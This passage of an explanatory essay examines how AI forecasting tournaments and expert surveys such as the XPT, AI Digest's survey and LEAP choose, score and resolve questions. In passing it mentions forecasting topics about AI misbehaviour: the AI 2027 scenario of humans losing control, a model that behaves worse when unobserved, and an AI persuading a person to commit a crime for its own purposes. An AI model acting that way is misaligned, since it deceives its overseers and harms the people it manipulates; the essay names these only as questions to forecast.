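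For AI, however, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, so those four can be scored on their own. The benchmarks include MMLU, which tests knowledge in many school and university subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
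|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Mean Brier score, treating each as a yes/no question | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mean logarithmic score | −2.60 | −1.55 |

Both groups did badly, but the experts did better on every row, typically giving the actual outcome 2.8 times as much probability as the other group did.

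All four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and a forecaster who underestimated it was bound to miss them all, so they aren't four separate successes. The institute also featured these four to show that forecasters had underestimated AI, so they may be the AI questions on which low forecasts did worst.

The XPT had other AI questions, including three on computing. One was about the cost of computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert $60 million. Hadshar compared these forecasts with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training run of 2023 cost about $60 million. The superforecasters' median was therefore probably already too low a year before the deadline. Some of the teams that expected low spending had argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million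 for years and that money might no longer be easy to raise.

"Expert" also refers to different people on different questions. So few AI specialists answered the computing questions that Hadshar pooled all the experts, about a third of whom worked in fields other than AI or existential risk. For the date of advanced AI, Hadshar reports a median of 2046 from nine domain experts and 2060 from 32 to 34 superforecasters. With only nine experts, replacing one or two of them could move the median by years.

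### Why "no change" was so hard to beat

The XPT's individual entrants lost to the "no change" and trend baselines, but carelessness alone doesn't explain this. Both groups of entrants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median entrant. A list with many rare events favours "no change" even over a perfect forecaster.

Suppose a list has ten unrelated events, each with a 5% chance of happening. Predicting "no change" means giving every event a 0% chance. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten happens, in which case "no change" gets a perfect score of 0 and a forecaster who correctly says 5% scores 0.0025. The forecaster does better only if at least one event happens, so they lose to "no change" more often than not, even though they score better on average over many such lists.

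Slow-moving quantities also favour the trend rule. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached only 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, so a forecast of little change was far more accurate than either.

The median of the entrants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

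The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between that accuracy and the long-run estimates were all close to zero. This is not surprising, because the early questions were near-term ones about hydrogen prices and benchmark scores. The next questions come due in 2030, and one depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists.

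### A list built around one view of AI

AI Digest, a project that publishes guides to AI progress, surveyed 421 people on 11 questions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, said the questions roughly reflected the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, its abilities surge, and humans risk losing control. Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Four asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The other two were about company revenue and public opinion.

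| Question (for the end of 2025) | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
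| OpenAI cybersecurity risk rises to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI chemical, biological and nuclear risk rises to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI model autonomy risk rises to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI persuasion risk rises to high | Medium | 40% | None, as OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
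| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecasts right or fairly close on every benchmark except Cybench. That verdict is slightly generous to the OSWorld forecast. The best known OSWorld score was 66.3% when Epoch AI wrote the verdict, but it was later corrected to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13.

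The median forecast on FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it pooled two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The AI Futures Project counts 138 ranked entrants from before o3 and 275 from after.

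For both large underestimates, Cybench and revenue, the organisers had given respondents a starting value that was too low. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey listed 35% as the best Cybench score because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure relied on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, the correct figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the number they saw by two or three. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer but still too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold over the next year.

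Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the answer, which is about right. On revenue, only 58% did, so respondents were much too confident.

When only a few questions are scored, a single answer can change the result a lot, as it did for the questions on OpenAI's ratings. The median forecasts on the three that resolved have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. In May 2025 the organisers expected the chemical, biological and nuclear question to go unanswered, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked that risk. If that question had gone unanswered, the mean for the other two would have been 0.14, and the forecasters would have looked skilled.

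### What the list could and could not decide

These forecasters look accurate about the pace of AI on the benchmark questions, far too cautious on revenue, and too excited on public concern. The organisers asked five questions about benchmarks and one each about revenue and public opinion, so the benchmarks dominate the overall impression.

The respondents' outlook was also close to the organisers'. AI Digest recruited mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The AI Futures Project observed that this group was about right on benchmarks, which on a naive reading would suggest that the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030.

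That inference doesn't hold up, because the same list equally supports the conclusion that the world is on track for a later date. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 averaged +0.059 on the benchmark questions (higher is better), and those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it is not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

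Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects human-level AI soon, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores mean for the arrival of human-level AI. People who disagree about this can give identical answers to five benchmark questions. To distinguish their views, a list would need more questions about what AI does outside tests, such as how many firms use it for a given job or how much output per worker changes. The only question of this kind was about revenue, and its result went against the expectation that usefulness would lag behind scores.

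Lifland also decided the survey's answers and chose its scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, though three colleagues at the AI Futures Project entered under their own names. Because he was anonymous, he could get no public credit for a good result, but people with one view of AI still helped to choose the questions, competed on them and ruled on the outcomes.

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest described their 2026 list as covering benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. The description does not mention OpenAI's risk ratings, which had supplied four of the 11 earlier questions. Including uplift brings the list somewhat closer to measuring effects on real work. The organisers again focused on the developments they thought most important to track.

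Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and came third in the 2025 survey, published her own list for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Several of its measures are harder to saturate than a single benchmark, including an Epoch AI index that combines 37 benchmarks and can add new ones. She also paired easier tasks with harder ones. She was about 80% confident that by the end of 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and about 80% confident that it could not organise a typical wedding for 100. Such pairs can show whether progress is slower or faster than expected. But many of the tasks are hard to test directly, and she planned to rely on the judgment of friends who know the field.

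### How prizes distort forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true probabilities. Entrants competing for a top-place prize instead want to maximize their chance of winning it, and when there are few questions, the forecasts that do so differ greatly from their true probabilities.

Suppose 20 equally skilled entrants compete for a single prize, and all of them believe that some AI milestone has a 20% chance. An entrant who reports 20% has a 5% chance of winning. One who reports 95% will almost certainly lose if the milestone doesn't arrive. If it does, this entrant scores 0.0025 on the question while everyone else scores 0.64, and on a short list of questions that lead is nearly enough to guarantee the prize. Reporting 95% therefore raises the chance of winning from 5% to almost 20%, even though it worsens the expected Brier score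 on the question from 0.16 to 0.72.

Sempere and Lawsen measured the effect in simulated tournaments with five numerical questions, 30 ordinary entrants and one perfect forecaster, who knew the exact odds of every outcome. Winning meant finishing in the top three, and the perfect forecaster did so 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Pure chance would give about 9.7%, so even perfect knowledge gave only a small advantage over five questions. The perfect forecaster could raise their chance of winning to 16.2% by misreporting the centre and spread of one forecast, or to 17.3% by misreporting the spread of two. These are the best results among many distortions that Sempere and Lawsen tried, each over 5,000 simulated tournaments, so they are probably slightly too high by chance.

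The incentive to distort any one answer fell sharply once the list had about 10 questions, but this reassures organisers only if the questions are unrelated. Questions about AI progress tend to be related. AI Digest found that people who gave high forecasts on one of its questions usually gave high forecasts on most of the others. An entrant who exaggerates progress on every question is in effect making one large bet, so a list of 11 questions protects against distortion much less than its length suggests.

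Reputation and status can also serve as prizes. The Good Judgment Project could not pay for accuracy, so its forecasters competed for these instead. Good Judgment Open, its public successor, rewarded rank with a title. Forecasters in the top 2% with more than 100 predictions could become superforecasters. In the discussion with Tetlock, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, but one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed that someone who believes 95% may do best to say 100%.

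Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers had to require at least three comments from each participant after the first round. One of the site's top 10 forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially when money was at stake. The institute behind the XPT also gave prizes for good written arguments, so entrants could be rewarded for making their rivals more accurate.

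Scoring formulas can produce distortions without any prize. Good Judgment Open and similar sites used a score that multiplied a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's life during which they had a forecast standing. A question's life ended when it resolved, and this matters for any question that can resolve yes early but can resolve no only at its deadline. Sempere and Lawsen's example is an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, on a question that otherwise runs for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the whole of the question's life and the early forecast p counts in full. If not, those weeks are only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

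0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and it is lowest, and so best, at p = 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should say 74%. Dividing by the planned length of the question in both cases restores 10% as the best answer.

Forecasts on Good Judgment Open about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started out too high, as this incentive would lead one to expect, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately. They also considered whether the Good Judgment Project had benefited from the same flaw in IARPA's tournament. They concluded that even an undeserved advantage of 10% to 20% would not have changed the winner, because the project's superforecasters had been 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team. The flaw matters for AI forecasting because "Will a system reach this score by that date?" is one of the most common forms of question,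 and such a question can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until the deadline.

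## How expert surveys choose their questions, and which answers can be scored

Tournament organisers choose questions that will separate good forecasters from bad ones. Organisers of expert surveys want to know what a group such as AI researchers or economists believes, so they ask about whatever their readers want an opinion on, including events decades away. Even a mistaken answer is useful to them, because it records what the group thought at the time.

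The choice of people matters more in a survey than in a forecasting tournament. If all the optimists ignore a survey, its median forecast shifts and misrepresents expert opinion, whereas their absence from a tournament doesn't change anyone else's score. Survey questions can be looser, because an organiser who doesn't plan to score anyone can ask about 2070 or leave a term vague. This looseness becomes a problem when readers want to know which experts to believe.

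### Milestones for machine-learning researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known older surveys. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about 32 milestones, from folding laundry and playing Angry Birds to writing a best-selling novel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), AI Impacts reused the questions in later rounds with slight changes. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks.

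Keeping the list of questions nearly fixed lets organisers compare rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of beating humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But most of the 2023 respondents had not taken part in 2022, so the shift could come from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers answering. Some teams have tried to separate these two causes by comparing only the answers of people who took part both times.

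AI has since reached several of the milestones, some of them early. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help, and coding agents can now do both.

Those forecasts are hard to score because the surveys asked when each task would be "feasible", rather than when AI would do it. A task was feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. This wording avoids the problem with the Angry Birds question, because a task can count as feasible even if no team attempts it. But outsiders see only what labs did, which doesn't show when they could first have done it. If a chatbot writes good essays in late 2022, the task may have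 become feasible in 2021 or earlier, so nobody can say whether a forecast of 2021 was better than one of 2023.

The details of a task can also become ambiguous over time. The essay had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text. Many schools now also use software that looks for AI writing, and the same essay may pass one check and fail the other.

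None of this mattered much while the aim was to learn what experts thought. As Murphy and colleagues point out, these surveys paid people the same regardless of accuracy, so the organisers didn't need to settle exact dates.

### How LEAP finds people and questions

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people roughly every month, plans to continue for at least three years, and pays prizes for accuracy.

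| Group | Completed at least one of the first three surveys | Base pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| US public | About 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute recruited them from lists of about 4,000 names that it compiled from citation counts, conference papers, company staff and think tanks, and from 172 people whom invitees recommended. Roughly one in twelve took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of the initial invitees but 28% of the respondents to the first survey. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the invitees and 8% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues therefore weighted the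 answers to match the list of invitees, and found that their main results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for the traits they measured, and lab employees who have time to fill in a monthly survey may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute expects experts to spend 30 to 40 minutes on it. Ideas come from academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the public writings of AI leaders, the institute's earlier research, an academic advisory board and the panelists themselves. The staff turn these ideas into questions with resolution criteria and sort them into five categories: what goes into AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, what effects it has, and broad scenarios. These categories cover a wider range than the AI Digest survey, whose questions were mostly about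 benchmarks.

Panelists sometimes help choose the questions. In the first survey wave, the institute asked them to describe in their own words the main cognitive limitations of AI in 2025 and 2030. It turned the replies into a list that included hallucination, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, it asked what percentage of expert panelists would call each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030. This method finds topics the staff might have missed, but the list is limited to what panelists had in mind in mid-2025.

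The institute asks one-shot questions, which it can add quickly when a new model or policy dispute appears, and recurring questions, which it intends to repeat once a year. The first repeat, in Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), was about the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

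The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times, which avoids the uncertainty in the AI Impacts trend. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. For superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and for the public from 7.18 to 7.25. These shifts don't show that anyone's first answer was bad, because all the panelists saw the same news, and a single run of surprising news can push everyone the same way.

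### Turning answers into scores

LEAP collects three kinds of answer and scores each with a proper scoring rule, including the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single-number forecasts. Under squared error, the best number for a panelist to report is the mean of their probability distribution.

For most quantities, panelists give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The 25th percentile is the value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. If a forecaster reports v for the percentile τ (written as a fraction, such as 0.25) and the outcome is x, the penalty is

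τ(x − v) if x is above v, and (1 − τ)(v − x) if x is below v.

Raising v by one unit adds 1 − τ to the penalty when the outcome falls below v and subtracts τ when it falls above. These effects cancel on average when the chance of the outcome falling below v is τ, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the percentile honestly.

For example, the institute asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answers for the three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. If the true share turns out to be 18%, a panelist who gave those numbers would get a total penalty of 4.75, while a more confident panelist who answered 15%, 18% and 21% would get only 1.5. If the share turns out to be 30%, the penalties would be 12.75 and 16.5, so the cautious panelist would score better. A yes/no question would give organisers much less information for comparing panelists.

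The institute prefers to settle outcomes with public data. Where no good data exist, it plans to ask the panel on the resolution date for "nowcasts", or best estimates of the current value. It is also testing methods such as the XPT's reciprocal scoring, though it used none of them in the first three waves. Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 for extending this kind of scoring to things that have no outcome, such as how insightful an explanation is.

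Two of LEAP's prominent questions depend on the panel more directly, because panelists' later answers will determine the outcomes. One concerns AGI, and the other led to a public dispute.

### The scenario question

In the first wave, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress.

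Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal worked out why it matters. Three questions had become mixed up, and the same person should answer them differently. The table shows the best answer to each for someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and expects the panel to make some mistakes.

| Version of the question | Where it appeared | Best answer |
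|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The main text of the report | 23% |
| How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey | 35% |

The 36% is based on a 90% chance that most of the panel picks "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that it does if progress is not, which gives 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36. For the share of panelists who pick "rapid", suppose it would be 85% if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. LEAP penalises squared error on such answers, so the expected share is the best answer to report. If LEAP penalised absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

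The same formula can be solved for the chance of rapid progress implied by a published answer of 23%. That chance is (23% − b)/(a − b), where a is the share of the panel that would say "rapid" in a rapid world and b is the share that would say it otherwise.

| Share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share saying "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
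| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The original report was right only in the first row, where panelists trust the panel completely. Even these calculations assume that panelists answered the question as written, which titotal doubts. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. The institute had also dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because panelists had read it in opposite ways. If some panelists gave the chance of rapid progress and others gave the share of the panel that would choose it, no formula can recover what the group believes from their answers.

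Bouchard separately objected, in a comment on titotal's article, that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. At the time, Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it as the best match. But "slow" then covers everything from stagnation to useful domestic robots, which fits poorly with the report's description of it as a plateau near current abilities.

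### Testing the institute's defence

The institute accepted the point about wording. It changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, and made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It defended the question itself on three grounds.

The strongest argument for asking panelists to predict how the panel will vote in 2030 on which scenario came true is that their answers can be scored. If people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, a plain question about the chance of rapid progress would have no agreed answer, but the panel's vote would still provide a result to score against. But a score is useful only if it separates people with different views, and this one may not. Suppose one panelist thinks rapid progress is 24% likely and expects the whole panel to vote correctly. Another thinks it is 5%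 likely, but expects 20% of the panel to vote "rapid" regardless and the rest to vote correctly. Both should predict that 24% of the panel will vote "rapid", so they will get the same score whatever happens, although the first thinks rapid progress is nearly five times as likely.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's writers, also argued that the panel's view is worth more than any one member's. If Bob would call the world "rapid" whatever happens, asking him to predict his peers' answers still yields something useful that the institute can reward for accuracy. A commenter added that researchers often ask people about others' opinions because it reduces the pressure to give an acceptable answer. These are reasons to ask the question, but the answer is still not Bob's own forecast of AI. Titotal noted that an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has an even chance of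 happening, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

Karger also replied that the error leaves the report's main findings intact, since each rests on several pieces of evidence. This is largely right. In every row of the table above, rapid progress is less likely than not, so the finding that most panelists expect slower progress than the heads of AI labs still holds. But the error does undermine the number itself, which readers were always likely to quote alone and which the institute had cited twice in its own launch post. Good Judgment made a related complaint about the fifth wave in February 2026, objecting that the institute's summary of what superforecasters expected from AI forecasting had lost the nuance of the full report.

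Titotal proposed that panelists first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody could score. They would then give the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if a given scenario came true. The institute could score both of those answers. The extra answers would also expose misreadings, because together they imply what share of the panel a person should expect to say "rapid". Someone whose answers imply 35% but who writes 23% has probably answered the wrong question. The extra questions would lengthen a survey that already takes experts longer than the institute intended.

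In Wave 8 the Forecasting Research Institute used a cleaner form of panel vote for AGI. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%, with 2050 as the median year if it happens. Because a majority either agrees or doesn't, the answer is a probability. It should also be close to the chance that AGI will exist, since panelists would have decades to accept a clear fact. The year is a less reliable guide to when AGI will exist, because it also depends on how quickly panelists are persuaded.

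A question settled by a panel's vote can be scored only if there is still a panel when the vote is due. LEAP's minimum commitment of three years ends in mid-2028, but its scenario vote is due at the end of 2030. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The people who vote in 2030 will differ from those who answered in 2025, so a panelist could score better by correctly guessing who would stay, without knowing any more about AI.

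### The first outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's early reports on individual questions suggest that panelists were too cautious about benchmarks. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

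A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each one is worth nearly 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The panel's forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, so it missed by about three.

The second case concerns METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. In Wave 8, the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and the other two were only slightly above the reported figure with seven months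 still to go. Most panelists answered too early to have seen the result, but those who answered in the last three days could have. Similarly, o3 came out during the AI Digest survey.

Both results match the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier finding that forecasters in the XPT underestimated AI progress, but they aren't yet a fair sample of the panel's forecasts. Both questions are about the highest value reached by a deadline, and that value can only go up. Underestimates can therefore show up before the deadline, while overestimates can be confirmed only once it arrives, so underestimates will appear first even if the panel overestimates just as often. The same problem affects yes/no questions that can resolve yes early but no only at the deadline. A fair ranking has to wait until the deadline and then include every question that was due.

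### What a survey needs before it can rank people

The most obvious requirement for scoring a forecast is a near deadline. LEAP meets it better than the older surveys, which mostly asked about periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. Some of its questions were due by the end of 2025, and many pair a date in 2026 or 2027 with one in 2030 or 2040. But experts differ most about later dates. On the question about work hours, differences between experts accounted for 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030, with each expert's own uncertainty accounting for the rest. A ranking based on the early dates will therefore compare panelists on the answers where they differed least.

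Some questions with near dates also can't be scored soon. In Wave 9, the institute asked experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2026, once assuming slow AI progress through 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The median forecast was $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. The FBI will publish its figure long before 2030, but nobody can tell which forecast to score until someone decides how fast progress was.

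Criteria must also specify the data source and which version of it counts. When the institute asked panelists about work hours assisted by generative AI, it told them the share was about 2%. The economists behind that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A change of method that moves the figure this much could affect forecasters' ranking more than any difference in their skill.

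Precise criteria can still miss the event that people had in mind. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Panelists who expected a government to act soon were right, but their forecasts have earned no credit for it yet. Keeping to the wording is still safer, because an institute that changed its criteria after the news would be choosing the outcome itself.

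The list must also be long, and every panelist should answer all of it. At five or six questions a month, LEAP will have asked about 180 to 216 questions after three years, including repeats, but detecting a gap of 10 percentage points between two forecasters takes roughly 340 unrelated yes/no questions. Percentile answers carry more information than yes/no ones, which reduces the number needed, but questions about AI progress are seldom unrelated, which increases it. Missing answers also make forecasters harder to compare. LEAP adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions and ties a panelist's chance of a prize to the share of questions answered. But some panelists decline questions because they have inside information, so a ranking will lack their answers on the subjects they know best.

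## Appointing judges for outcomes that written criteria cannot settle

LEAP's panel will vote on its own scenario question because no public data could settle it. Other organisers leave such decisions to a resolution council, which may be a group of experts or a single person. A council lets organisers include questions they would otherwise have to leave out, though it doesn't choose the question set.

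Metaculus rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort. Writers can meet that limit by asking about something easy to check, but that may not be what they wanted to know. The original Good Judgment tournament asked whether China and a neighbour would have a violent confrontation in the South China Sea. The writers had Chinese military aggression in mind, but the criteria depended on whether anyone died, and the incident that decided the question was a Chinese fisherman stabbing a South Korean coast guard officer. Letting judges consider what the writers meant would ease the trade-off between rigor and relevance that Karger and colleagues describe, but it would also make the answer partly a matter of opinion.

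### Four kinds of question that need a judge

In 2019 the company Parallel Forecast, run by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, started the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of volunteer AI researchers whose judgment any forecasting project could request. Terraform and Goldhaber presented it in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, together with a dictionary of AI terms and the 2019 database of 76 AI questions. The founders hoped the council would make four kinds of question usable.

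Counterfactual questions are about what people could have done. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicts that by 2020 a program will be able to learn superhuman Othello purely by playing against itself. By 2020 the methods exist, since DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, but nobody has applied them to Othello. The forecast is wrong if read strictly. The council's version resolves yes if experts would be more than 95% confident that the experiment would succeed with 2020 technology and a set budget. Like the word "feasible" in the AI Impacts surveys, this wording means forecasters don't have to guess whether anyone will run the experiment. But they do have to guess how confident the experts would be, because the question resolves no if the experts are only 90% sure.

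Similarity questions compare results on different tests. Researchers often abandon one benchmark for another, and judges could decide whether a program that plays a new version of the video game Dota 2 is as strong as OpenAI's earlier program was on the old one.

Other questions need a judge only to define a term. A forecaster might predict that a program will learn a game without "hard-coded domain knowledge", and the judge has to decide how many hints its programmers may build in.

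Valuation questions ask how good or plausible something is. The founders' example was how plausible a research plan for AI safety would seem to a named evaluator in three years. The same difficulty arises outside forecasting platforms. Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, bet at odds of 10 to 1 on a list of things AI might do, including "Pulitzer-caliber" writing. Someone will have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-caliber book. One reader thought that the hardest items on the list went well beyond AGI, while another thought that two of them could be feasible.

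### What became of the council

The founders planned to start with at least five members, from different organisations and branches of AI, and perhaps grow to 20 or more. Members would meet about once a quarter to settle a batch of requests. Each would spend about three hours on a batch, plus two to six hours of overhead, so even a panel of five would use 25 to 45 hours of researchers' time per batch. The verdicts would go into a public database and guide later cases.

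The first round was due to last about a year. The council seems to have become inactive after that without issuing a well-known verdict, and its database is no longer easy to find. In 2023, *AI safety forecasting questions* still relied on an unnamed council for many of its questions. It said this would make them more resolvable "if you had a resolution council willing to go ...", and it gave such a council several different jobs.

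| Job for the council | Example from the 2023 list | What the council would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a hidden quantity | The Chinese government's total spending on training AI models from 2024 to 2040 | Its best estimate, since the government probably won't publish one |
| Replace a source that disappears | When a model will reach 95% on RobustBench, a test of resistance to manipulated inputs | Its best guess, if nobody maintains the benchmark |
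| Interpret a vague phrase | Whether a lab will report a model that "behaves worse" when it thinks nobody is watching | A ruling on what counts |
| Judge whether a hidden event happened | Whether an AI has persuaded a person to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes | A probability that it has happened |

The compilers thought that having a council settle how much extinction risk comes from a very large training run would partly defeat the purpose, since its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. The last job in the table also needs a platform that accepts a probability as an answer.

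Metaculus reserves its own Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% by impact. For these questions, the resolution criteria name a person or group to pick the answer that best fits the question. Staff resolve all other questions by reading the criteria much as a court reads a contract, and if neither yes nor no fits, they leave the question unscored.

Most AI questions probably don't need a council of judges. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Some of the other 42 had not yet reached their deadlines.

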